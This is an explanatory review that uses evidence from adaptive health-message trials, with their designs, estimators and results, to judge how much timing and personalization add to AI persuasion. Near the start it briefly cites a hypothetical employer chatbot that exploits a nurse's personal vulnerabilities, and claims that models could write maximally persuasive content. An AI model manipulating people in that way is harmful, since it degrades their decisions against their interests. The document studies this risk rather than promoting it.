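# How much timing and personalization add to AI persuasion: evidence from adaptive health trials

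## Why look to health trials to judge AI persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write an argument on almost any subject and adjust it as the other person replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, lists an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in which AI shifted agreement on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, at least in writing.

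Many warnings go further and hold that an AI which knows the person it is talking to, and can pick its moment, will persuade far better than one with neither advantage. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media, imagines a nurse who has told an employer's chatbot about poor sleep, burnout and money trouble after a divorce, and who then asks it whether to take extra shifts at reduced pay. The chatbot knows enough to find the argument that will work. Lachman adds that such systems could gauge a user's emotional state and exploit it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) leaves timing aside and argues that a model that understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write "maximally persuasive content".

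### Four quantities in one claim

This is plausible, but it runs together four quantities that could be of very different sizes:

1. The effect of any message: what changes when a program sends something instead of nothing.
2. The gain from timing: how much more the same message does at a moment chosen by the clock, or by the recipient's state or situation, than at an arbitrary one.
3. The gain from personalization: how much more a message does when its sender chose or wrote it using data about the recipient. The comparison is with a generic message, one written for everyone.
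4. The gain from learning: what a program adds by observing a person's responses over weeks and adjusting both message and time.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose people walk 200 steps in a given half hour when they get no message. A generic message at a random moment raises that to 230. Choosing a better moment raises it to 236, also fitting the message to the person raises it to 240, and months of learning raise it to 243. The finished program adds 43 steps, 30 of which come from sending any message at all. Its makers could still truthfully advertise a personalized, adaptive system that raises walking by more than a fifth.

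If the last three quantities are large, personal data and constant access to people are what need guarding. If the first dominates, a system that reaches everybody already has most of the power, even with no information about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leans towards the second possibility for mass persuasion, arguing that exposure to content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure.

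Experiments with AI have so far tested only part of what timing and personalization could add to persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on personalization mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 percentage points and others finding small gains or none. The typical study measures agreement before and after a single text or conversation, so it cannot show what better timing would have added or what a system could learn about someone over months.

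Health researchers have run those missing experiments because they needed to know which messages, at which times, were worth interrupting people for. When a program sends too many messages about exercise or smoking, people stop noticing them or give up on the program.

### Persuasion, manipulation and accepted goals

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This possibility of resistance distinguishes it from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's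 decision-making. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since built tests of AI models on these definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. The process of manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, but the outcome is harmful only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change goes against the target's interests.

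The line between the two kinds of persuasion is blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. One popular test counts an influence as manipulative if it bypasses rational deliberation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that taking someone's word for something also bypasses deliberation but isn't manipulation.

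A reminder to walk is awkward for the same reason, since it contains almost no argument. Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describe the suggestions in their walking app, HeartSteps, as cues to action, and a cue works mostly by arriving when someone can act on it. It is acceptable largely because the recipient signed up for it. The people in their year-long trial, HeartSteps II, were overweight, inactive adults who gave informed consent, wore an activity tracker for a week before the app unlocked, and chose the times of day at which walking suggestions could arrive. Health messages usually persuade people towards a goal they have already accepted. Lachman, too, counts reminders to exercise or take medication as welcome influence.

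That limits how far the results carry over to an AI working against someone's interests. Willing recipients resist less, which should make the measured effects larger. But walking takes far more effort than moving a slider on an opinion survey, and a one-line notification is much weaker than a long conversation with a chatbot, which should make the effects smaller. The health trials are probably better evidence about the relative sizes of the four quantities than about how far an AI could move anyone in total.

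### A day with a walking app

HeartSteps is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a program that repeatedly uses current data to decide whether to send support and what to send. Designers of such programs want to reach people when they are at risk or open to change, as long as they are also able and willing to use the help. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* calls this ability and willingness receptivity.

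On a hypothetical weekday, an office worker's app follows the HeartSteps II rules. At 6 a.m., it randomly decides whether to send an encouraging message, with a four in seven chance of sending one. This time it does, and the message is on the phone when the worker wakes. The app's first chance to suggest a walk comes at 8:30, but the worker has just walked from the station and taken 900 steps in the last hour, so it sends nothing.

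By 12:30 the worker has hardly left the desk. The program checks the time, the weather, whether it is a weekday, and whether the phone is at home, at work or somewhere else. It again randomly selects whether to send a message, and this time it sends a suggestion to take a short walk in the sun. At 2:30 p.m. the tracker shows fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes, which triggers a random draw for a different message, a suggestion to get up and move briefly. Neither that draw nor the one for the 3:30 walking slot results in a message. At 5:45 the phone has no signal. At 8 p.m. a suggestion arrives, but the worker is on the sofa and ignores it.

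A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that picks an action based on the current situation, observes a reward and updates its choices. Here, the algorithm updates overnight, raising the odds of a walking suggestion in situations where this worker tends to respond and lowering them elsewhere.

The program decides whether to send a message, and which one, at moments called decision points. These are the time of the morning message, the five walking slots and the checks for long sitting, which number over a hundred a day for an inactive person. Each type of message has its own proximal outcome, which the researchers measure soon afterwards: steps in the next 30 minutes for a walking suggestion, steps over the whole day for the morning message, and the time until the worker gets up for the message about sitting. The distal outcome is the lasting result the program is meant to achieve, here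 a habit of regular activity.

A short-term gain may not lead to a long-term one. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives two possible reasons: the short-term effect may be too weak to matter, or someone who walks at lunch because of a message may walk less in the evening.

At 8:30 and 5:45 the worker was not *available*. A person is available at a decision point when a message can reach them and would be safe and sensible to send. For walking suggestions, HeartSteps II treats people as unavailable if they received a message about sitting in the last hour, if they walked more than 250 steps in that hour or more than 2,000 in the last two, or if their phone is offline. The first HeartSteps trial also sent no suggestions when the phone's sensors suggested the person was driving, and it let people turn suggestions off for up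 to eight hours.

The trial does not randomize people when they are unavailable, such as while driving, so its results do not cover those moments. The designers have already removed the worst moments before the experiment starts, so a "random" moment in such a trial is a fairly good one. A comparison with truly arbitrary moments, including those when people are driving, might show a larger gain from timing.

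### Three kinds of trial

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers assign each person once, say to the whole app or to no app, and compare the groups months later. This is the right way to find out whether a program works, but it measures only the combined effect of the program's parts. HeartSteps II has a tracker, a weekly goal, a planning tool and several types of message, and if its users walked more than people without it, nobody could tell which part was responsible. A single assignment can still test one feature if two versions differ only in that feature. BariFit, a program for people who have had weight-loss surgery, gave each participant one of two algorithms for setting daily step goals and kept it in place for all 120 days.

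A micro-randomized trial randomizes each participant again at every point where a message could be sent. The first HeartSteps trial could send walking suggestions at five times a day for 42 days, which gave 210 decision points per person. At each one where the person was available, the program sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. The researchers could then compare the half hours after a suggestion with the half hours after none, largely within the same people. Because suggestions were sent at random, good moods and fine weather are about equally common in both sets of half hours. The comparison measures the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not the person read it. In pilot tests, roughly one suggestion a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket.

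The sequential multiple assignment randomized trial works more slowly, re-randomizing people after some weeks according to how they have responded. Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022), in *MCMTC*, describe a hypothetical one with 400 smokers. Half start with a meditation app, and half with the app plus a daily message recommending a way to cope. Suppose that at week two, 200 of the 400 report having smoked in the past seven days. The researchers then randomly assign those 200 to either two online advice sessions or a more frequent weekly series, while the others continue as before. After six months, the researchers can compare the two starting treatments across all 400 people and the two kinds of extra help across the 200.

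*Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* summarizes a trial of this type that Gonze and colleagues ran on a physical-activity app. Participants whose step counts did not improve were randomized a second time to the app alone, the app with tailored messages, or the app with both tailored messages and game elements.

Nahum-Shani and colleagues choose between the last two designs based on how fast the relevant condition changes. Micro-randomization suits an urge to smoke, which comes and goes within hours, while the other design suits a failure to respond to treatment, which takes weeks to show.

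### Reading the numbers

The trials report their results in a few units. One is the standardized effect, which is the difference between two groups divided by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome typically varies. If daily step counts have a standard deviation of 4,000 and a morning message adds 200 steps, the standardized effect is 200 / 4,000 = 0.05. If the standard deviation were only 2,000, the same 200 steps would give a standardized effect of 0.1. A small standardized effect can therefore reflect an outcome that varies a lot as well as a weak message.

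Trials that randomize the same people over and over are attractive because they can detect very small effects with few participants. Spruijt-Metz and colleagues calculated that following 46 people for a year would give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, which they call "very small", even for the message they randomized only once a day. By the standard formula, an ordinary two-group trial that measured each person once would need nearly 17,000 people to detect a standardized effect of that size.

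Percentage points express the difference between two percentages. If 40% of people take a walk without a message and 44% do with one, the gain is 4 percentage points, or a 10% relative increase. Relative figures can make small effects sound large. Lachman writes that studies show personalized content to be 65% more persuasive than the alternatives, but that could describe a message that changes 3.3 minds in a hundred instead of 2. Many AI experiments report points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. A 12-point shift may mean that most people moved a little, not that 12 in every hundred changed sides.

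A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose a trial estimates that a message adds 20 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 44. The interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown that the message has any effect, but it also includes 44, so the trial has not shown that the message is useless. An estimate of 1 step with an interval from −2 to 4 would be much stronger evidence that the message is useless, although a hasty summary might describe both trials as having found "no significant effect".

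## How can the part played by timing or personalization be separated out?

A micro-randomized trial measures the effect of sending something instead of nothing. To find out what timing or personalization adds, researchers also need to know how much that effect varies between moments and between people, and how much of that variation a program could use.

### The effect of sending now

Most analyses of these trials estimate the causal excursion effect, which Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016) defined in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*. It is the expected difference in the proximal outcome between sending a message now and sending none, given the person's current state and averaged over the messages they have already had:

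β(t, s) = E[ Y(past messages, send) − Y(past messages, don't send) | available at t, state = s ]

Here t is the decision point, Y is the proximal outcome, and E is an average. Nobody observes both versions of Y for the same person at the same moment, so the effect can only be estimated as an average over many moments. Until decision point t, the person has received messages according to the trial's random draws. The "excursion" is a departure from that schedule for a single decision.

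The analyst chooses what the state includes. If it includes nothing, β is one overall average effect. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses this version to study the reviews that students get after practising with an AI. If the state includes location, β can take one value at home and another elsewhere. Messages are randomized but locations are not, so a larger effect at home doesn't prove that being at home makes the messages work better, though this hardly matters for deciding when to send them.

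Because the definition includes past messages, the effect of a message depends on the schedule it is part of. Qian and colleagues imagine one program that sends a suggestion every other day and another that sends four a day. The same suggestion could work well in the first and do almost nothing in the second, where people have stopped paying attention. Boruvka and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the sending probabilities with any estimated effect. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that the sign of the effect in a given state indicates whether the program should send more or less often in that state than it did in the trial.

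### Weighted and centered least squares

The usual way to estimate the effect is a form of regression called weighted and centered least squares. For the average effect of a walking suggestion, it goes like this:

1. Drop the decision points at which the person was unavailable.
2. Choose a rough model that predicts the outcome from earlier information, such as steps in the previous half hour. A good model reduces noise, but a bad one doesn't bias the estimated effect.
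3. Pick a reference probability of sending, say 0.3. Weight each decision point by the reference probability of what happened there (0.3 for a message, 0.7 for none), divided by the probability the program actually used.
4. Center the message indicator by subtracting the reference probability, so that it is 0.7 where the program sent a message and −0.3 where it didn't. After weighting, this indicator averages zero whatever the person's history, which keeps mistakes in the rough model from leaking into the effect.
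5. Fit the regression. The coefficient on the centered indicator is the estimated effect. Compute its standard error in a way that allows for the resemblance between one person's many half hours.

To see how the effect depends on a state, the analyst adds the product of the centered indicator and that state to the model. The reference probability may then vary with the state too. The first HeartSteps trial sent suggestions with a constant probability of 0.6, so the natural reference probability is 0.6 and every weight equals 1. The weights matter when a program is more likely to send suggestions in some situations than in others.

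Suppose people are free at half of their decision points and busy at the other half. A message adds 40 steps when they are free and none when they are busy, so the true average effect is 20. The program sends with probability 0.5 to free people and 0.1 to busy ones. Ordinary regression that adjusts for being free or busy, but assumes a single effect, gives about 29 because least squares counts each state in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the sending probability. This is 0.25 for free moments and 0.09 for busy ones. The weights in step 3 make the data look as if the program had sent with probability 0.3 in both states, which returns the estimate to 20.

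Boruvka and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. The probability of sending a message depended on whether the program had just sent one and on a state that also changed the message's effect. The true average effect was −0.20. As the state's influence grew, the estimate from ordinary regression went from −0.17 to −0.10, while the estimate from weighted and centered least squares stayed at −0.20. In the worst case, a common variant that models the correlation between successive measurements produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 57% of the time.

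Another problem arises when earlier messages alter later states, even if the probability of sending a message is constant. Researchers often analyse repeated measurements with multilevel models, which give each person their own baseline. Fitting such a model mixes information across a person's whole record, so it combines the errors at 12:30 with covariates from 3:30, such as the steps someone took just before then. Those steps partly depend on what the person did after 12:30, including their response to any message, and Qian and colleagues show that this can bias the estimated effect. Weighted and centered least squares avoids the problem by treating the half hours as separate when it estimates the effect, and allowing for their correlation only in the standard error.

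### What timing can add

With an effect for each state in hand, the value of timing takes two lines of algebra. Let S be the state at an available decision point, τ(S) the effect of a message in that state, and π(S) the probability that the program sends one there. Compared with silence, the program adds E[π(S)τ(S)] per decision point. A program that sends just as often but ignores the state adds E[π(S)] × E[τ(S)]. The difference is the value of timing:

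E[π(S)τ(S)] − E[π(S)] × E[τ(S)] = Cov(π(S), τ(S))

The contribution of timing is the covariance, across states, between the probability of sending a message and the message's effect. It is large when the program concentrates its messages in states where they work much better than in others. If a message works equally well in every state, the covariance is zero and timing adds nothing.

The benchmark here, random sending at the same rate, follows *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019), which compares rules for deciding whom to treat with treating the same share of people at random. The shares have to match because a rule that treats 80% of people can produce a better average outcome than one that treats 20%, even if the first does worse than treating a random 80% and the second does better than treating a random 20%. Similarly, an app with "smart" timing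 that also sends more messages could look successful even if its timing were terrible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the standardized effect of a message is normally distributed across moments, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05, and that people will tolerate a message at half of those moments. Messages sent at random would have an average effect of 0.05. A program that could predict every effect perfectly would send messages only at the half of moments with the largest effects. The upper half of a normal distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average effect per message would be 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09. Averaged over all decision points, including those without a message, the effect would rise from 0.025 with random sending to 0.045 with the program, and the gain of 0.02 is the covariance.

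Real programs predict effects imperfectly. If the predictions have correlation r with the true effects, and both are normally distributed, the extra 0.04 per message shrinks to r × 0.04. The average effect per message is then 0.07 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.058 with a correlation of 0.2, at which the predictions account for 4% of the variation in effects.

Timing adds this much only because the number of messages is limited. In the example, sending a message at every moment would add 0.05 per decision point, more than sending only at the best half of them. If interruptions had no downside, timing could help only by skipping the 16% of moments when the message backfires, which would raise the gain from 0.050 to 0.054. In practice, the average effect wouldn't stay at 0.05 if people got a message at every opportunity.

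When fewer messages are allowed, the effect per well-timed message is larger. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that the best policy for treating a fixed fraction of cases achieves, per case treated, the average effect within the most responsive fraction. With messages at only one moment in ten, perfect timing would achieve 0.138 per message. But the gain over random sending, averaged over all decision points, would be 0.009, less than half the gain with messages at half of all moments.

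### What personalization can add

When a program will send everyone one of two messages, personalization should be compared with sending everyone whichever message works better overall. Personalization may not beat this benchmark even if the messages' effects vary between people. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical experiments. In the first, treatment B works better for people with low incomes and treatment A for people with high incomes, so assigning treatment by income beats giving everyone the same one. In the second, B's effect also depends on income, but B beats A at every income level, so any policy that gives some people A is worse than giving everyone B.

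Let D be how much better message A works than message B for a particular person, and suppose that A is better on average. Perfect personalization switches to B exactly those people for whom D is negative, and improves their outcome by −D. The gain over sending everyone A is therefore

E[max(−D, 0)] = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where the right-hand side applies if D is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of the curve below a given point. With μ and σ both 0.05, the gain is 0.05 × 0.242 − 0.05 × 0.159, or about 0.004. Put differently, about 16% of people do better with B, by 0.026 on average, and 0.16 × 0.026 is about 0.004. Perfect knowledge of every recipient adds less than a tenth of what the program gains by sending everyone A instead of B.

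Imperfect knowledge reduces the benefit of personalization more than the benefit of timing, because a prediction changes the choice only if it is strong enough to outweigh A's average advantage. The table compares the two examples.

| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Gain per message from timing | Gain per message from choosing between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0.040 | 0.0042 |
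| 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | under 0.0001 |

These numbers depend heavily on A's average advantage over B. If A and B were equally good on average and the standard deviation stayed the same, always choosing the better message for each person would add 0.02. With ten messages that are equally good on average, where any two differ from person to person as much as A and B do, always choosing the best one would add about 0.054. This is a reason to take personalization by language models seriously, since a model can write any number of versions. But the model still has to predict which version suits each person, and if its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the actual effects, the gain from ten messages falls to about 0.011.

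### The comparisons a trial needs

To measure each gain separately, a trial needs five arms, and the four that send messages should send equally many:

1. No message.
2. Random: messages drawn at random from the library, sent at random available moments.
3. Best single message for all, also at random moments.
4. Fixed personalization: a rule, set in advance, that uses data about the recipient to choose the message.
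5. Learned policy: an algorithm that starts from the same rule and updates it from people's responses.

Comparing randomly chosen messages with no message measures the effect of sending anything at all. Comparing the best single message with random ones measures the gain from knowing which message works best overall, which requires no personal data. Comparing fixed personalization with the best single message isolates the effect of personalization. Comparing a learned policy with fixed personalization isolates the effect of learning, provided that both choose from the same messages and moments. PEARL, a trial of messages about physical activity, had several of these arms.

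Skipping the third arm and comparing personalization with random messages can exaggerate the value of personalization. In the example with A and B, a random mixture does 0.025 worse than sending everyone A, and perfect personalization does 0.004 better. The comparison with random messages would show a gain of 0.029, about seven times the true value of personalization, and most of that gain would come from no longer sending B to people who do better with A.

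Timing needs its own comparison, because if a system changes the message and its timing together, researchers can't tell which one helped. They can split the fourth arm into one version that adapts only the message and another that adapts only the timing, or they can randomize both within the same trial. *Personalizing digital mental health*, an analysis of a text-message trial that measured mood three hours after each message, crosses the type of message with the time window for sending it. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, Lin and Qian (2025) extend weighted and centered least squares to several kinds of message, so that researchers can compare a walking suggestion with a stretching suggestion as well as with no message.

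A fixed rule doesn't always need its own trial arm. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes testing a rule on a separate group that follows it from evaluating it afterwards with data from people whose treatment was random. The second approach uses the cases in which the random treatment happened to match the rule. It avoids the expense of another arm and works well when each person gets one treatment. It is riskier over months of messages, because people treated according to the rule every day would develop different habits and a different level of annoyance from those in the trial. Researchers also shouldn't choose the best rule and measure its benefit on the same people without correcting for the luck that helped that rule come out on top. Imai and Li handle this by repeatedly splitting the data, developing the rule on one part and testing it on the other.

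### From the next half hour to lasting change

Even a trial with a perfect set of arms could mislead if it measured only steps in the next half hour. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) defines a counterpart to the causal excursion effect for distal, or long-term, outcomes. It compares the distal outcome when the program sends a message at one decision point, if the person is available, with that outcome when it doesn't, while all other decision points follow the trial's usual schedule.

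In one of Qian's examples, messages at neighbouring decision points undermine each other. Suppose each message adds 10 steps to the distal outcome, but every back-to-back pair takes away 8. If the program sends with probability p, one more message adds 10 − 16p steps, since it may have a neighbour on either side. That comes to 6.8 steps when p is 0.2 and only 0.4 when p is 0.6. At the higher rate, the program still adds about 3 steps per decision point compared with sending nothing (10 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.36), even though an additional message adds almost nothing. Multiplying the effect of one message by the number sent would therefore badly understate the effect of the whole program.

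Messages can also change who is available later. If a suggestion makes someone less reachable for the rest of the day, its long-term effect includes the loss of whatever later messages would have achieved. An immediate measurement misses that loss, and it can also miss a delayed benefit. Boruvka and colleagues point out that a student who gets an afternoon suggestion for something to do instead of smoking may not act on it until the evening.

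Qian applied the long-term measure to the 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial, using average daily steps in week six as a proxy for habit. One suggestion in the first five weeks raised that average by an estimated 69 steps (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). With 175 decision points and a 0.6 probability of sending a suggestion at each, effects of that size would add up to more than 7,000 extra steps a day, which is implausible for inactive adults, so the estimate is probably mostly noise. The estimated effect was 344 steps for a suggestion at the first decision point (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 steps with each later one (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian interprets this as evidence that early messages do more to form habits, which is plausible, but both intervals include zero.

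*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) splits the long-term effect of a suggestion into the part that comes through steps taken in the next 30 minutes and the part that does not. In HeartSteps, the first part grew in relative importance as the study went on. If that is right, the immediate step count was a poorer guide to lasting change early in the study, when the suggestions may have mattered most.

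## What does one tailored message change in the hours after it arrives?

The first HeartSteps trial, published in 2018, ran for six weeks with 44 adults, 37 of whom were included in the analysis. The app tailored its suggestions to each person's situation, including where they were, whether it was a weekday and how much they had just been moving. Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, or about 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The evidence for this effect was borderline (p = .06, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if suggestions did nothing). Qian and colleagues' interval for the increase, converted from their logarithmic scale, runs from −1% to 31%.

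The app made two kinds of suggestion, equally often. Suggestions to walk for two to five minutes increased step counts by 24%, or 59 steps (p = .02). Suggestions to break up sitting, for instance by stretching for a minute or two, had no detectable effect on step counts, but step counters detect stretching poorly.

The suggested walk is 200 to 500 steps, at about 100 steps a minute. A gain of 59 steps is roughly what we would expect if people took the walk after 12 to 30% of the suggestions and ignored the rest. People responded far more at the start of the study, when a walking suggestion increased their steps in the next half hour by 107%, or 271 steps.

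Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalyzed the trial using the trackers' minute-by-minute counts to see when people took the extra steps. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion, and the response tapered off by about 40 minutes, so the original half-hour window missed the end of some walks. Suggestions to break up sitting started with a larger effect than the walking suggestions but lost it much faster over the six weeks, so the average for the whole period hides their early effect.

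### A bigger trial with a smaller effect

A trial with far more data has since found almost no effect on walking. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports on myBPmyLife, a six-month program for people with high blood pressure. Participants chose four times a day, and at each of these decision points the program had a 25% chance of sending a notification. Half of the notifications were about activity and half about salt. The program tailored the activity messages to the time of day, the weather, the person's mobility and whether it was a weekend. The analysis covers 287 people and 187,517 decision points.

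In the hour after an activity message, people took 1.01 times as many steps as in the hour after no message (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04). People averaged 456 steps in such an hour, so the estimate is about 5 extra steps and the upper limit is about 18.

The longer window doesn't explain why this effect is so much smaller than the one in HeartSteps. An extra 35 steps on 456 would still be an increase of nearly 8%, well outside the interval. But the HeartSteps estimate was so imprecise that a true effect of 2 or 3% would fit both trials, so they don't strictly contradict each other. If they do disagree, the larger trial deserves more weight on the average effect over months, but it provides little evidence about a burst of enthusiasm in the first few days of a different program.

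The trial compared tailored messages with no message, so the 1% effect already includes whatever the tailoring contributed. Unless generic messages would have made people walk less, this kind of tailoring can't have added much more than 4%, the top of the interval.

Many of the same researchers had earlier got a more encouraging result from the VALENTINE message trial. Golbus, Shi and colleagues reported it in *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (2024). The 108 participants were starting cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise program for people with heart disease. Over six months, the trial randomized them a total of 70,552 times to receive either a text on their smartwatch or no text. The researchers again measured steps in the next hour. They analysed Apple Watch and Fitbit users separately because the two devices measure activity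 differently.

In the first 30 days, Fitbit users took 17% more steps after a text (95% confidence interval 7 to 28%), but the texts had no detectable effect after that. For Apple Watch users, the estimated increase was 10% in the first 30 days (−1 to 20%), 1% from day 31 to day 120 (−4 to 5%) and 6% in the last two months (0 to 11%). A tailored message can evidently get people to walk more, at least when they have recently had heart trouble and just signed up for help with it.

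VALENTINE also contains a small test of the most familiar kind of personalization, since about half of its 284 texts addressed recipients by their preferred name. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of texts with and without the name. For Apple Watch users, the effect with the name was 0.99 times the effect without it (0.93 to 1.04), and for Fitbit users the ratio was also 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06). In the first month, when texts worked best, the estimated effects were smaller with the name, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.89, though both intervals included 1. Using a name is a very shallow kind of personalization. The trial never compared its tailored texts with generic ones, so it cannot show whether matching the text to the weather or the time of day was worthwhile.

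### Why might the messages have done so little?

Golbus and colleagues offer several explanations for the null result in myBPmyLife, including that participants already averaged 7,408 steps a day before the messages began and had little room to improve. In an exploratory analysis, the less active participants did take 4% more steps after a message (1.00 to 1.08). But the VALENTINE patients started from about the same level, between 7,000 and 7,500 steps a day, and still responded in the first month. Atluri and colleagues also found no significant difference in response between more and less active VALENTINE patients. A ceiling on activity may therefore explain at most part of the null result.

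The second explanation is that the program had too little data to tailor its messages well. It used none on recent activity or on psychological factors such as motivation. HeartSteps took recent activity into account and had much larger effects early on, which fits this explanation, but the two trials also differed in their participants, messages and message frequency. Only a trial that varies the data available to the program could show whether the explanation is right.

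Golbus and colleagues also suggest that the effect may have been smaller than they expected, so the trial had too little data to detect it. That is possible, but an interval that ends at 1.04 excludes a large immediate effect.

The messages may have worked later than the researchers looked. myBPmyLife was part of an ordinary randomized trial with 602 people. The control group got a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor but neither the app nor the messages. After six months, people with the whole program were walking 489 more steps a day than the control group (95% confidence interval 22 to 956) and consuming 285 mg less sodium (108 to 462), but their blood pressure had not fallen further than the control group's.

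The immediate responses can explain almost none of those 489 steps. The program sent about one activity message every two days, so even if each had added 18 steps, the upper end of the interval, that would come to 9 steps a day. To explain the whole gain, each message would have had to add about 1,000 steps after the first hour, or cause small lasting changes that built up over months.

Golbus and colleagues think the app may have caused the effect, since it let people set goals, track their progress and get feedback. If so, the messages mattered mainly because they brought people back to the app. The comparison with the control group can't settle this, because everyone who got the app also got the messages.

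### Opening an app is easier than changing a habit

The salt messages in myBPmyLife give this account some support. They encouraged people to look up lower-salt versions of foods they often ate or bought. In the hour after a message, app use was 1.96 times as high as without one (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 2.10), and searches for low-salt foods were 2.13 times as high (1.73 to 2.53). The researchers chose these outcomes after the trial, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

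Over the next 24 hours, however, people recorded no more lower-salt food choices after a message than without one (ratio 0.93, 0.83 to 1.04), so the messages clearly affected use of the search box more than recorded food choices. People had to enter those choices in the app themselves, so some may have eaten differently without recording it. The lower sodium intake in the program as a whole makes that a little more plausible.

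Notifications had an even larger effect on app use in Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomized users at 8 p.m. every day for 30 days. Each time, a user had a 30% chance of getting the app's standard reminder to fill in the mood and drinks diary, a 30% chance of getting one of 30 new messages, and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Among the 349 people they analysed, a notification made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 4.3).

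Neither kind of notification used any data about the recipient. The plain reminder, which was identical for everyone, multiplied the chance of opening the app by 3.7. The researchers wrote the new messages with feedback from behavioural scientists to make the app seem more useful, and these worked about as well, multiplying the chance by 3.4.

Any opening counted, and many were brief, with a median session of 35 seconds in this group. Some would have happened without a notification. In the first hour, about 13% of people opened the app after a notification and 4% without one, a gain of 9 percentage points. Over 24 hours, the figures were about 35% and 28%, a gain of 7 points, so perhaps a quarter of the extra people who opened the app at 8 p.m. would have opened it later that evening or the next day without the notification.

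Bell and colleagues also assigned some users to get no notifications for the whole month and others to get the standard reminder every morning. The median user stopped using the app after 7 days without notifications and after 11 with the daily reminder, but the difference between the groups' curves could be due to chance (p = .42). The trial had recruited less than a third of the 2,000 people it needed, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few days. The app is meant to change people's drinking, but the drinking diaries were too patchy to analyse because people skipped entries or filled in several days at once.

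Ratios make the contrast between app use and behaviour look starker than it is. Hardly anyone opens a drinks diary in a given hour without a reminder, so a few extra people multiply the rate. Everyone takes some steps in most hours anyway, so a few extra walks raise the step count by a smaller proportion. In absolute terms, a Drink Less notification got about 9 people in 100 to open an app. If the small HeartSteps trial was right, its walking suggestions may have led to a short walk 12 to 30 times in 100, which is at least as large an effect. The equivalent for myBPmyLife is much lower, because its upper limit of 18 steps would mean that no more than 9 messages in 100 led to even a two-minute walk.

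The size of the measured effect also depends on the length of the window. The salt messages doubled app use over one hour, whereas food choices were measured over a whole day. In Drink Less, the ratio for app use fell from 3.5 over an hour to 1.26 over a day, and the effect on app use in myBPmyLife would probably have shrunk similarly. Messages seem to change app use more than behaviour, but part of the gap comes from measuring app use just after the message, when the effect is at its peak.

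### A week of messages

The Intern Health Study measured what people did over a whole week. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) followed 1,565 doctors through the first six months of their internship, a year when depression is several times as common as in the general population. Every week, the program randomly assigned each intern to a week of notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to a week without any. Interns assigned to notifications got one on about half of the days that week.

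On average, activity notifications raised step counts and sleep notifications lengthened sleep, but both effects were small. Notifications in general made mood slightly worse, which is the clearest case of harm from messages in these trials. The researchers saw no effect on longer-term mental health.

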